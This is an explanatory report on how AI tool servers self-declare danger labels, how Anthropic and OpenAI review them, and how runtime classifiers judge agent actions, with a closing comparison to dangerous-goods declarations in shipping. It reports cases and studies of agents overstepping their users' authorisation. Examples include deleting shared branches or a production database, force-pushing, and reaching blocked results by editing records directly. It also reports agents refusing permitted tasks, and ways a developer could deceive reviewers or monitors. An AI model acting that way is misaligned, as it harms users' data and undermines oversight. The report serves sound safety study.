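
Anthropic calls a listed server a connector. According to Anthropic, the developer enters the server's address in a submission portal, which groups the server's tools by whether their annotations declare them read-only or write. The portal flags any tool without a title or annotation. The developer must confirm that they have run every tool and must accept seven policy statements.

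Anthropic tells developers that Claude can run tools annotated as read-only without asking for confirmation of each call, but always asks before running tools annotated as destructive. Anthropic also says that a business administrator can choose one permission setting for a whole category of tools, such as the read-only ones. If those categories follow the annotations, a delete tool falsely marked read-only would be in the category that an administrator is most likely to have set to "always allow".

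The two directories define "destructive" slightly differently. Anthropic wants the label on tools that "modify or delete data". OpenAI wants it left off tools that only add something, such as a new bug report. It's debatable whether adding a bug report modifies the tracker's data, and a server normally sends both companies the same annotations.

### Why tools have to be split

Anthropic rejects any tool that can both read and write through a general-purpose request. A typical example is a tool named api_request that fetches a record when the model sets its "method" parameter to GET and deletes one when the model sets it to DELETE. Even if the tool's description explains the difference, the developer has to provide a read-only tool and at least one separate write tool. Anthropic prefers separate tools for creating, updating and deleting.

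As with a terminal tool, no single label on api_request can be right for every call. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls, 95 to fetch records and 5 to delete them, and the host asks the user about everything except read-only tools.

| How the developer labels the tools | Calls that prompt the user | Needless prompts | Deletions without a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool, marked read-only | 0 | 0 | 5 |
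| One tool, marked destructive | 100 | 95 | 0 |
| Two tools, each marked correctly | 5 | 0 | 0 |

With a single tool, even an honest developer has to choose a label that either understates the risk of some calls or overstates the risk of others. After the split, both labels can be true, and a reviewer can test each by calling the tool it describes. OpenAI has a similar rule against a "generic executor", a single tool that could let the model reach operations the developer hasn't listed separately for review.

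Splitting a tool works when the kind of operation determines the danger. It doesn't help with PocketOS's problem, where the danger depended on which volume the agent deleted. A developer also can't easily split a tool that runs terminal commands. Even the distinction between GET and DELETE is a convention among web programmers, and a badly written service may change its data in response to a GET.

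### What a reviewer can see

Anthropic automatically scans each submission for policy compliance and, by default, lists it as a Community connector. It may then promote a listing to Verified review, in which people run a functional test of each tool. An automatic assessment picks candidates for this review by how useful they are to Claude's users, so a delete tool with few users may never get that test, even if one call could do serious damage. Once connected, Community and Verified connectors get the same access to a user's data, but before the user connects a Community connector, Claude warns that nobody has reviewed it in depth.

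A reviewer who calls delete_file in a functional test and sees the file disappear will know that a read-only label on that tool is false. But if the reviewer calls search_files and gets the right results, they can't tell whether the server also sent those results to another company. Both directories mainly list remote servers, which run on the developer's machines or a cloud provider's, so a reviewer sees only what goes in and what comes back. A dishonest developer could also program the server to skip the harmful step when it recognises the reviewer's account. Anthropic tells users that verification isn't a security audit and that a connector's tools can change afterwards.

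Developers can easily change their tools after review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* said that a developer could add or change tools by updating the server, that there was "no scheduled re-review", and that Claude would pick up the new tools the next time it connected. A later version omits the remark about re-review but still does not require resubmission. Anthropic says a developer must wait for a reviewer to change a connector's display name, yet the developer can change what the connector's delete tool does without waiting. Anthropic's directory policy does mention "ongoing reviews", and Anthropic reserves the right to test a server at any time, but it accepts no obligation to monitor it.

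OpenAI checks more after approval. It periodically fetches each server's list of tools and compares it with the published one. A new tool stays hidden until it passes automated checks, and a changed tool keeps its old definition until the new one passes. A developer who moves a server to a different domain must submit a new plugin, which guards against the unexplained address changes that Kraishan found in the official registry.

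These scans check the tool's definition, which the developer writes. OpenAI stores that definition but not the server's code, and changes to the code take effect before any scan. If the developer changes search_files to delete each file after reading it but leaves the name, description and annotations alone, the scan will find no difference.

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter version of this comparison. The server would publish a signed record containing the tool's version number and fingerprints of its definition and the other software it depends on. A log would keep every record, and the host would compare the current definition with the approved one before each call. This would catch a changed label sooner than a periodic scan. But the developer of a remote server would still report which software it runs, and the signature would prove who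 made the report, not that it was true.

### What a false label costs, and who gains from a listing

Neither company appears to publish how many servers it rejects or removes, or how many false annotations it finds. The only available figure is from April 2026, when Anthropic's *Connectors Directory FAQ* attributed 30% of rejections to missing tool annotations. The FAQ gave no total and now only links to other pages. Missing labels are also much easier to find than false ones. So there is no way to estimate p, the chance of detection in the deterrence condition.

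The penalty F is mostly the value a developer loses with the listing, since neither directory's rules mention fines. Anthropic's terms make developers vouch for the accuracy of what they submit and cover any claims against Anthropic that arise from their software. That could be expensive, but only if somebody brings a claim, and the clause protects Anthropic rather than the user who lost files. Removal would hurt an established company that finds customers through the directory but would hardly matter to someone who listed a server last week. OpenAI's identity check should, however, make it harder for that person to return under another name.

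Developers may have reasons to choose a milder label besides reducing the number of confirmation dialogs. In *Android ChatGPT blocks Apps SDK widget app destructive tool before MCP*, a developer reported that ChatGPT on Android refused to run the app's delete_zone tool, while the web and iPhone versions ran it after asking for confirmation. This looks like a fault rather than a policy, but a developer in that position would be tempted to try a milder label.

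The directory's owner also has mixed incentives. More connectors make the assistant more useful, and Anthropic makes every listed connector eligible for suggestion in users' chats. DirJournal (2026) counted 369 connectors in Anthropic's directory on 19 June. Listing servers by default after an automatic scan helps a catalogue grow quickly, and leaves most of the checking until a connector has proved useful. But bad listings could damage the company's reputation, and developers can't choose a more lenient reviewer, as a firm can when it chooses its own auditor. There is no public evidence that either company has relaxed its standards to add listings. The complaints about slow and repeated rejections suggest that OpenAI, at least, was willing to turn developers away.

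### Rating a tool from its description

Someone with no access to a server can still read what its author has written about it. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* rates 6,108 tools from two research collections to show agents fewer dangerous tools when they search for one. Level 2 covers small, reversible changes, level 3 covers sensitive data and lasting changes, and level 5 covers large-scale harm such as breaking into a system.

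The three language models gave identical ratings for 84.4% of tools in the collection with standardised descriptions, but for only 45.7% in the other, whose descriptions were vaguer and more varied. A person then rated 150 randomly chosen tools without seeing the final labels. The person's rating matched the label for 60.0% of them and was within one level for 77.3%, leaving 34 tools on which the two differed by two levels or more. Most of these 34 tools might have access to personal, financial or health data, but their descriptions didn't make this clear, and the person had assumed they did. With only one human rater, it is hard to tell which rating was right, and the descriptions may not contain enough information to settle it.

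*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checked text-based labels against the tools' code. The labels concern a narrower danger than deletion, which is that a stranger could plant instructions in material the tool passes to the model. A program called MCPSEC read only the names, descriptions and input specifications of 177 tools from 20 popular servers, and flagged 143 of the tools. For each one, it judged, among other things, whether the stranger's text would arrive intact, whether the tool's output could carry an instruction, and whether the server would filter it.

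The researchers first made the same three judgments from the same text, and agreed with the program 82.5% of the time on average. After they read the source code and judged again, agreement fell to 66.4%. The program's labels hadn't changed, so the fall came entirely from the researchers revising their judgments. Agreement fell most, from 86.7% to 62.9%, on whether the output could carry an instruction, because a description often doesn't say what a tool returns. The code wholly or partly ruled out 38 of the program's attack scenarios. In 24 of those, the tool returned only identifiers, counts or status codes, in which nobody could hide an instruction.

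Those errors overstate the danger. The program flagged 94 of the 95 tools that the researchers later confirmed as vulnerable. They couldn't safely test all the others, so its false positive rate is unknown. The analysis cost only $1.65 per server, and Zhang and colleagues suggest running one like it when a directory lists a server or a user installs one. Outsiders can do little else to check servers that run remotely and offer neither public code nor a downloadable package, which made up 16.0% of the 18,770 servers in the official registry when the researchers counted.

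The method assumes, as Zhang and colleagues openly state, that the description is truthful about what the tool is meant to do. Shi and colleagues found a PDF converter that was described as working locally but uploaded files to an outside service. Anyone who read only its description would give it a low rating. An outside rater's independence doesn't help when the only evidence comes from the tool's author. Text-based ratings are more useful against careless labelling. If a tool is described as permanently deleting files but annotated as read-only, a rater can spot the contradiction without seeing any code.

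### A proposal for certified labels

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose replacing MCP's optional hints with labels that every server must supply. Separate labels would show what a tool can do (such as read, write or execute), whether data is confidential, and whether the tool's output is verified or untrusted. Software outside the agent would check each call against rules based on these labels, then allow it, block it, ask the user or require a further step. A tool's author could also answer "unsure", which could trigger a question to the user. That option would have suited the developer with the session tool better than a forced yes or no.

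Doshi and colleagues give the example of an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user books an appointment at a sexual health clinic that clashes with a work meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and tells the user's coworkers why. The three tools involved, which list events, update events and send email, each work as intended. With the proposed labels, a rule could stop anything marked private from reaching a tool marked as writing to outsiders. The researchers built a formal model of such a system, and a program that searched every sequence of steps up to a set length found no leak once the rules were in force.

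That result assumes the labels are correct. If the email tool's developer labelled it as unable to write to outsiders, the rule would never apply and the diagnosis would go out as before. Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that labels from an open market need some other basis for trust. They suggest that companies buy only from trusted vendors or require certification before connecting a tool, and that software might eventually check some labels against the code. They don't say who would certify the labels, what evidence the certifier would need, or what would happen to a certifier who got one wrong.

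A certifier could establish in advance that the email tool writes to outsiders, but not whether next Tuesday's appointment is private, because the user hasn't entered it yet. Doshi and colleagues accept that something has to attach the privacy label while the agent is working.

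## Labels inferred at the moment of action: Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs terminal commands on a developer's machine. For its first year or so, it asked the user before most of these actions. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026) reported the launch of an alternative, auto mode, on 24 March 2026. In this mode, a second language model, the classifier, judges the agent's riskier actions just before they run and allows or blocks each one. Unlike a tool's author or a directory's reviewer, the classifier can consider what the user asked for and which arguments the agent chose.

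Anthropic built auto mode because many people had stopped reading Claude Code's permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of them, and anyone tired of approving them could switch off every check. Anthropic's log of internal incidents shows the risk of leaving agents unchecked. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared server, and another tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic calls such actions "overeager", meaning that the agent is working on the user's problem but goes further than the user would approve.

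### How auto mode judges an action

Suppose a developer types "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a project's version history, which can exist both on the developer's machine and on a server the team shares. The agent searches the project's files, edits a script, then issues a command to delete a dozen branches from the shared server.

The search runs without review because search is on Claude Code's fixed list of built-in tools that can't change anything. The edit does too, because it is inside the project folder, where the developer can usually undo it from the version history. The deletion fits neither description, so it goes to the classifier, as do most other shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

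The user's own rules apply before any of this. A company can forbid a command outright, and a developer can approve a narrow one in advance, such as running the project's tests. Auto mode ignores broad approvals such as "any Python command", because a Python script can do almost anything.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it decides only whether to allow or block the action, with instructions to err towards blocking. If it allows the action, the command runs. If it blocks the action, it receives the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and the second decision is the one that counts. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is seldom needed.

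More than twenty default rules list what to block, including destroying data, sending it outside the company and bypassing a colleague's review. Anthropic now ranks these rules, and by default only the rule against leaking data is absolute, though users and companies can add other absolute rules. An exception written by the user or company overrides the rest, as does a message from the user that describes the exact action. A user who asks the agent to "clean up old branches" hasn't mentioned the shared server, so the classifier should block the agent from deleting branches there. The agent then receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, which might be to delete only the local copies. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

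### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's explanation

Claude Code passes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls to the classifier, but removes whatever the agent wrote about those calls, such as "these branches are old and safe to delete". Such a comment is a self-declared label, and the agent, much like a tool's author, has a stake in how the action is classified. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about OpenAI's Codex, whose training to complete the user's task creates pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle. An agent's explanation can be biased towards "safe" even when the agent doesn't intend to deceive. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had guessed that the deletion would affect only the testing setup, and a classifier that read this guess might have accepted it.

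Claude Code also withholds what the tools return, such as the text of a web page, from the classifier, because a stranger may have planted instructions there. The classifier therefore lacks some useful facts. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent asks to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. When it added the agent's messages and the tools' output, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. When it supplied only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Without the user's messages, the classifier can't distinguish a deletion the user wants from a disastrous one.

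Anthropic's *Permission modes* says that Claude Code itself now checks for unsaved work before a command that would discard it and reports the result to the classifier, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of what would be lost. The classifier has less information when the agent sends code to a repository. According to Anthropic, it assumes that the repository is private unless the address and name, or something it can read in the conversation, indicate otherwise.

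### What it catches and what it misses

Anthropic published results for three sets of actions in March 2026.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Harmless actions blocked (false positives) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed (false negatives) | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed (false negatives) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

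The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage caught. The check in the earlier illustration stopped about 50 harmless calls in every 1,000. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, it would stop about 4, but with a false negative rate of 17%, it would miss one or two of the 8 dangerous calls.

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from actions an agent really attempted. It is also the least certain figure, since it rests on only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

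In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a branch. The classifier treated the request as consent, although the user had said nothing about overwriting history. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as consent. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

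Earlier approvals may be even weaker evidence than this suggests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. If a user clicked "approve" without reading, that click doesn't show that they wanted even the first action.

To approve a dangerous action under auto mode's current rules, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch to overwrite. One approval normally covers one action. This should produce fewer false "safe" labels, but it also brings back some of the tedium that auto mode was meant to remove. Users can also forbid actions in conversation, such as by typing "don't push". But the classifier rereads the conversation each time it checks an action, so a prohibition can be lost when Claude Code shortens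 a long conversation to save space.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode soon after its launch with 128 requests that deliberately left the target, scope or risk unclear. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of the dangerous ones. One reason was that the classifier never judges edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all the actions. When the usual command for cleaning up a system wasn't available, the agent often achieved the same effect by editing the system's records directly.

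Of the 160 actions it did judge, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues chose requests much harder than everyday work, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since, so these rates don't predict what a typical user would see today, but they do show how much the March figures depend on the mix of requests. Vague instructions made both kinds of error more common.

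Agents' own caution can also stop them from completing permitted tasks. *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) paired tasks that look risky but are permitted with tasks that look routine but aren't. GPT-5.5 let through only 0.5% of the forbidden actions but failed to complete 71.3% of the permitted tasks. An "uncensored" version of Qwen3.8-27B let through 33.6% of the forbidden actions and failed 9.8% of the permitted tasks. Some of the failures on permitted tasks are due to incompetence, but for 16 of the 17 systems, the most common failure on a matched pair was to handle the forbidden task safely and fail the permitted one.

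### How people do at the same job

A 17% miss rate is worse than a careful reviewer would achieve but better than no review, so the value of auto mode depends partly on how carefully people review commands themselves. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users were approving 97% of permission prompts. By itself, that rate doesn't show whether they were reviewing carefully, because nearly all prompts are for harmless commands and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

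The article's main experiment is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed, and both allowed the remaining 110.

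The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat.

The study's design probably understates how well people catch dangerous commands at work. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, and a developer has more reason to read a command aimed at the company's live database. Each tester also saw only one planted command, and it was blatant, so the experiment doesn't cover the cases the classifier had handled poorly in March, where the danger was obvious but it was doubtful that the user had consented. Anthropic paid for the study and sells the product that did better. These weaknesses can't fully explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but the gap could be much smaller among developers with something at stake.

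An independent study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), found no such gap. It had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved each action, a second relied on a model's review, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The group that set rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved each action and 14.5 points less than the group that relied on the model. The people who approved each action therefore did slightly better than the model, but the difference is too small to mean much in a study of this size. They also answered only 18 prompts, so they had little time to grow tired.

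Yan's third group shows that asking a person for approval doesn't by itself stop an agent from overreaching. Participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved most of what they were asked about, including 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran.

Approval prompts often give people too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the burden of review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. One such command was "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

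Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is more realistic but harder to interpret, because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

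Based on these results, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August, and has since made it the default for interactive sessions on every plan. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps the following week. The published figures cover only Claude Code, where many actions are terminal commands. In the other apps, an agent may send email or move calendar appointments through a third party's server. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

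### Codex and Qwen Code

Auto-review, which OpenAI released for Codex in April 2026, lets Codex work freely inside a sandbox. A separate reviewing agent judges only requests to act outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied 7. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. The sandbox limits the damage however an action is labelled, and it leaves the reviewer far fewer chances to be wrong. But the reviewer never sees an action that does its damage inside the sandbox.

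OpenAI says its reviewer can approve a low-risk action, or a high-risk one if the user has given enough authorisation. The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager cases. Its 9.7% miss rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which comes from real cases. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests, which OpenAI measured against what its users had approved. If those users were clicking by reflex, agreement with them shows that the reviewer is unobtrusive but is weak evidence that its decisions are right.

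Unlike Anthropic's classifier, OpenAI's reviewer receives the agent's visible updates and the tools' output, according to OpenAI's documentation. It doesn't see the agent's hidden reasoning, but it can run read-only checks, so it could look up whether job abc123 belongs to the user. Reading the updates and output also exposes it to the agent's account of its own action and to text written by strangers. Anthropic's tests favoured withholding both, but its classifier couldn't look anything up, so that result may not apply to a reviewer that can. Testers working for both companies found ways to get harmful actions past the reviewers, and the companies have since worked on fixes.

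Qwen Code, another coding agent, has almost the same layers as Claude Code, according to its *Auto Mode* documentation. It freely allows edits inside the project, keeps a list of safe tools and uses a two-stage classifier. The fast stage takes about 0.3 seconds and the slow one 3 to 5 seconds. To protect secrets, Qwen Code sends the classifier only the first 80 characters of the old and new text in a file edit.

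Auto mode is even stricter with tools from MCP servers. Unless the tool's author has opted in to sharing the arguments, the classifier receives only the tool's name, and it blocks most such calls. This is safe, but it makes an outside tool nearly unusable until the user writes a rule that allows it by name. Calls to that tool then skip the classifier, so the user replaces a judgment of each action with a permanent label on the tool.

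### Labels that the deployer writes in advance

The deployer, the company or person who sets an agent to work, knows things that no classifier can infer from a command, such as which database is live and which files have backups. It also suffers much of the loss if the label is wrong. Auto mode uses some of this knowledge by letting a company list its trusted repositories and sensitive systems. Until the company does so, the classifier treats any machine with "prod" in its name as sensitive. Claude Code ignores such settings if they come from the project's own folder, because otherwise a downloaded project could include a file that marked the project's commands as safe.

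*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes that deployers use five classes based on whether a mistake can be undone. Its examples are tools for databases and for Git, the usual program for keeping version histories.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Show pending code changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The deployer can put back the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Save changes to the version history | Act, then notify |
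| R2, compensable | A further action gets close enough, at a known cost | Create a database table | Ask, or use a budget agreed in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person or an unpredictable effort | Clear the list of changes marked for saving | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for it | Change records in a database | Never act alone |

A tool call's class can depend on its arguments, and an unknown tool counts as R4. A deployer can lower the class of a file edit to R1 by arranging to save a copy first, but can't lower the class of a disclosure, because a backup can't undo it.

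Waghmare and Sufi wrote draft classes for 536 tools and compared 481 of them with classes derived from the tools' own annotations. The classes differed for 118 tools, about a quarter. The annotation-derived class was more cautious for 85 of these and less cautious for 33. Annotations can't represent R2, the class for actions that can be reversed but with some loss.

The draft classes are also unreliable, so the disagreement doesn't show that the annotations were wrong. Sufi later rated 148 of the tools, using suggestions from an AI model. These ratings matched the draft classes for only 75 tools and were more severe for 67.

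Experiments in the same paper suggest why people disagree. When a colleague had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the saved copy undid the agent's mistake but also erased the colleague's work. Reopening a closed browser tab restored an unsaved draft from a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. A "reversible" label therefore applies only to a particular setup, and it can become false when someone else edits the file.

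The finer classes didn't reduce approval requests either. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs of harmless tasks. Their system, which also tracks what the agent has already read, would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that separates reading from writing.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, turn such labels into a score. For each tool that changes something, a person records which other tool undoes it, and assigns a weight w between 0 and 1 for their confidence in that record. An exact undo scores w. An undo that loses something, such as a cancellation fee, scores

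w × (1 − loss)

and an irreversible action scores 0. If undoing the agent's work takes several steps, the lowest score counts, and the system blocks anything below 0.80. To take invented numbers, a booking with w = 0.95 and a loss of 10% scores 0.855 and goes ahead, but with a loss of 30% it scores 0.665 and the system refuses it.

Kang and colleagues tried this with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Average task scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, but in retail the score of gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. These scores measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm, so a lower score could in principle reflect greater safety. A more likely explanation for much of the fall is that the system refuses actions that can't be undone even when shoppers ask for them,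 because the risk score it gives an action ignores whether the customer requested it. When the classifier in auto mode makes a mistake, by contrast, it has usually recognised the danger but misjudged the consent. A deployer could therefore reasonably use written classes to decide which actions need explicit consent, and use the classifier only to judge whether the user has given it.

### What the call doesn't show

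Auto mode's instructions tell the classifier to judge what a command will do, however innocent it looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier can read the script in the record of the agent's earlier calls. It can't do this for code that was already in the project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", a standard command for removing temporary files. What it removes depends on a file called the Makefile, so the same command can delete the build folder in one project and the source code and whole version history in another.

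Wu and colleagues' alternative, Caper, first runs each command in a sandbox and records which files it changed and what it tried to send. A language model then compares those effects with the user's request. If the model rejects them, Caper restores the sandbox to its earlier state. They tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary command caused hidden damage, and on 102 harmless versions with the same request and command. Damage occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks under Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% under six existing systems, including auto mode. Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions. Better evidence about an action can reduce both missed dangers and false alarms, whereas making the threshold stricter or looser reduces one and increases the other.

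A trial run isn't possible for a tool on someone else's server, because Caper cuts off the network during the trial. It does this because it can't undo anything that has left the sandbox. The classifier can't read the server's code in advance either. A storage server could have a tool named archive_file that actually deletes the file. If the user asks the agent to archive last year's reports and the agent calls archive_file on them, the call matches the request, so even a classifier that never misjudged consent would allow it.

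For remote tools, the runtime label still depends largely on what the tool's author declares. Yan had Claude Sonnet 5 classify 100 tools from their names, descriptions and input specifications. It agreed with human reviewers on the main type of action for 90.0% of the tools, and on the full set of types for 69.0%. But the reviewers had read only the same text, so a misleading description would have misled both.

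In Codex, a call that needs no approval because of the tool's annotations also skips Auto-review, so calls to a delete tool that its author has falsely marked read-only and non-destructive may never reach the reviewer. Claude Code always asks the user before running a tool whose author has marked it as needing the user's involvement, even when the user has written a rule to allow it. Relying on this label is much safer, because an author gains little by applying it falsely.

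A runtime classifier would have had more evidence in the PocketOS deletion, because the command contained the word volumeDelete. One of auto mode's current default rules blocks the deletion of any lasting resource that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. The classifier could have applied that rule without information about which volume held the production database, because nobody had asked for a deletion.

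### Who checks the classifier

Anthropic sells the agent, writes the classifier's rules, commissions the tests and decides when the results are good enough. It also benefits when the classifier interrupts less often. Among its business customers, users who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, though part of that difference may be because busy developers were more eager to turn it on.

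Customers' complaints also push the company toward leniency. Developers notice a needless block at once, but may not learn for weeks, or ever, that the classifier allowed an action it should have stopped. Few keep the records that would show the mistake. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. In terms of the deterrence condition, a company that made its classifier too lenient would gain from it every day, and its customers would be unlikely to find out.

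Other pressures work against leniency. Willison reports that, according to Anthropic's staff, almost everyone at the company uses auto mode, so the company suffers from some of its own classifier's mistakes. The classifier once stopped an agent that tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of Anthropic's computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Outsiders can also buy the product and test it, as Ji and colleagues did within two weeks of the launch.

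The company itself published the unflattering 17% figure, and its August article doesn't update it. The 89% comes from commands that researchers planted, so the 52 cases from March are still the most direct evidence of how often auto mode misses mistakes Claude makes unprompted.

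## Dangerous goods in sea containers: who declares them and what false declarations have caused

Container shipping has relied on self-declared danger labels for decades. A shipping line carries thousands of closed containers on a single voyage and normally opens none of them. Shippers tell the line what is inside, and they often pay less or avoid a refusal if the contents sound harmless. The line is in much the same position as a host that receives a tool's annotations but can't read the server's code.

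### What the shipper declares

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, publishes the rules in its International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code, which binds ships under the main treaty on safety at sea. The code sorts dangerous goods into nine classes by their main hazard. For example, class 3 covers flammable liquids, class 4.2 covers substances that can catch fire by themselves, and class 5.1 covers oxidisers, which can give off oxygen and feed a fire in nearby materials. Class 9 covers dangerous goods that fit no other class, including substances that poison sea life.

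The shipper, usually the manufacturer or exporter, has to work out the class. If the code lists the substance by name, the entry gives its class, a four-digit UN number and the packing rules. If not, the shipper has to compare the substance's properties with the code's criteria, which may require laboratory tests. The shipper then signs a declaration that it has described the goods fully and accurately, and has classified, packed, marked and labelled them as the code requires. Whoever fills the container signs a separate certificate about how it was packed.

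*Fire on board Maersk Honam at Arabian Sea on 6 March 2018* (2020), a report by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, describes the usual form for declaring dangerous goods. The form has 22 fields, including a free-text box for describing the goods. The report reproduces two real entries from that box, one detailed and one with only basic information.

The class determines how the shipper must pack the goods, where on the ship the container may go and what it may stand beside. Some pairs of substances need only be kept "away from" each other, while others need a whole compartment between them. The crew also relies on the class in a fire, and a shipping line or port may refuse some goods. Calcium hypochlorite, a swimming pool disinfectant in class 5.1, must travel on deck, out of the sun and with air around it, preferably where the crew can reach it. If the shipper declares it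 as something harmless, the container may end up deep in a hold under other containers.

### One container from factory to ship

Suppose a factory wants to export 20 tonnes of calcium hypochlorite. The factory, or a freight forwarder (a firm that arranges transport for others), books space with a shipping line and enters the product's name and class in the line's system. TSIB describes the next steps at Maersk, whose process it found similar to most other lines'.

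Maersk sends an empty container to the factory. The factory's workers fill it, attach any warning signs and close the doors without Maersk's involvement. Software may check that the class, UN number and name in the booking agree with each other, and a person looks further only if they don't. Specialists compare the booking with the code and with any national, port or terminal restrictions. A planner chooses a slot on the ship. When the container reaches the port, the authorities may pick it at random and check its warning signs against the paperwork. Finally, the ship's chief mate enters the cargo list into a computer that checks for dangerous goods in forbidden places.

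These steps can catch an honest mistake, such as a UN number that belongs to another class or two containers planned too close together, but they only compare records and don't check the powder itself. If the factory books the powder as "cleaning supplies" and gives no class, the dangerous goods specialists may never see the booking unless a screening program flags the wording. TSIB concludes that the process depends largely on what the customer first enters, and that shippers' declarations "are based on trust".

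Shipping lines can hardly open every container to check its contents. Maersk Honam, the ship in TSIB's investigation, took on 3,401 containers at Singapore between 28 February and 1 March 2018 and left with 7,860 aboard. Lines also share space on each other's ships. When they do, the partner line does the first screening, and the ship's operator may never deal with the shipper. A manufacturer's safety data sheet might show that the declared class is wrong, but lines don't require one for a booking. Most of the sheets aboard Maersk Honam were scanned pages that a computer couldn't search for keywords.

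### Why shippers misdeclare

The simplest motive for describing dangerous goods as ordinary cargo is to save money on each container, because shipping lines charge more to carry declared dangerous goods.

A refused booking can cost a shipper far more than a surcharge. According to Robin des Bois, a French environmental group, Maersk banned calcium hypochlorite, a pool disinfectant, from its ships in August 2015. The ban was reasonable, since the group lists six ships that had fires linked to the chemical between 1997 and 1999. But it also increased what a factory selling the chemical could gain from a false declaration. The deterrence condition shows by how much, using invented figures and a 1% chance of detection. If the false label saves a $500 surcharge, a penalty above $50,000 is enough to deter it. If it saves a sale worth $15,000 in profit that no line would otherwise carry, the penalty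 has to exceed $1.5 million. A ban therefore keeps honest shippers' goods off the ship but gives dishonest shippers a stronger reason to lie. This effect is smaller when shippers can book with another line that accepts the cargo, but it grows as more lines refuse.

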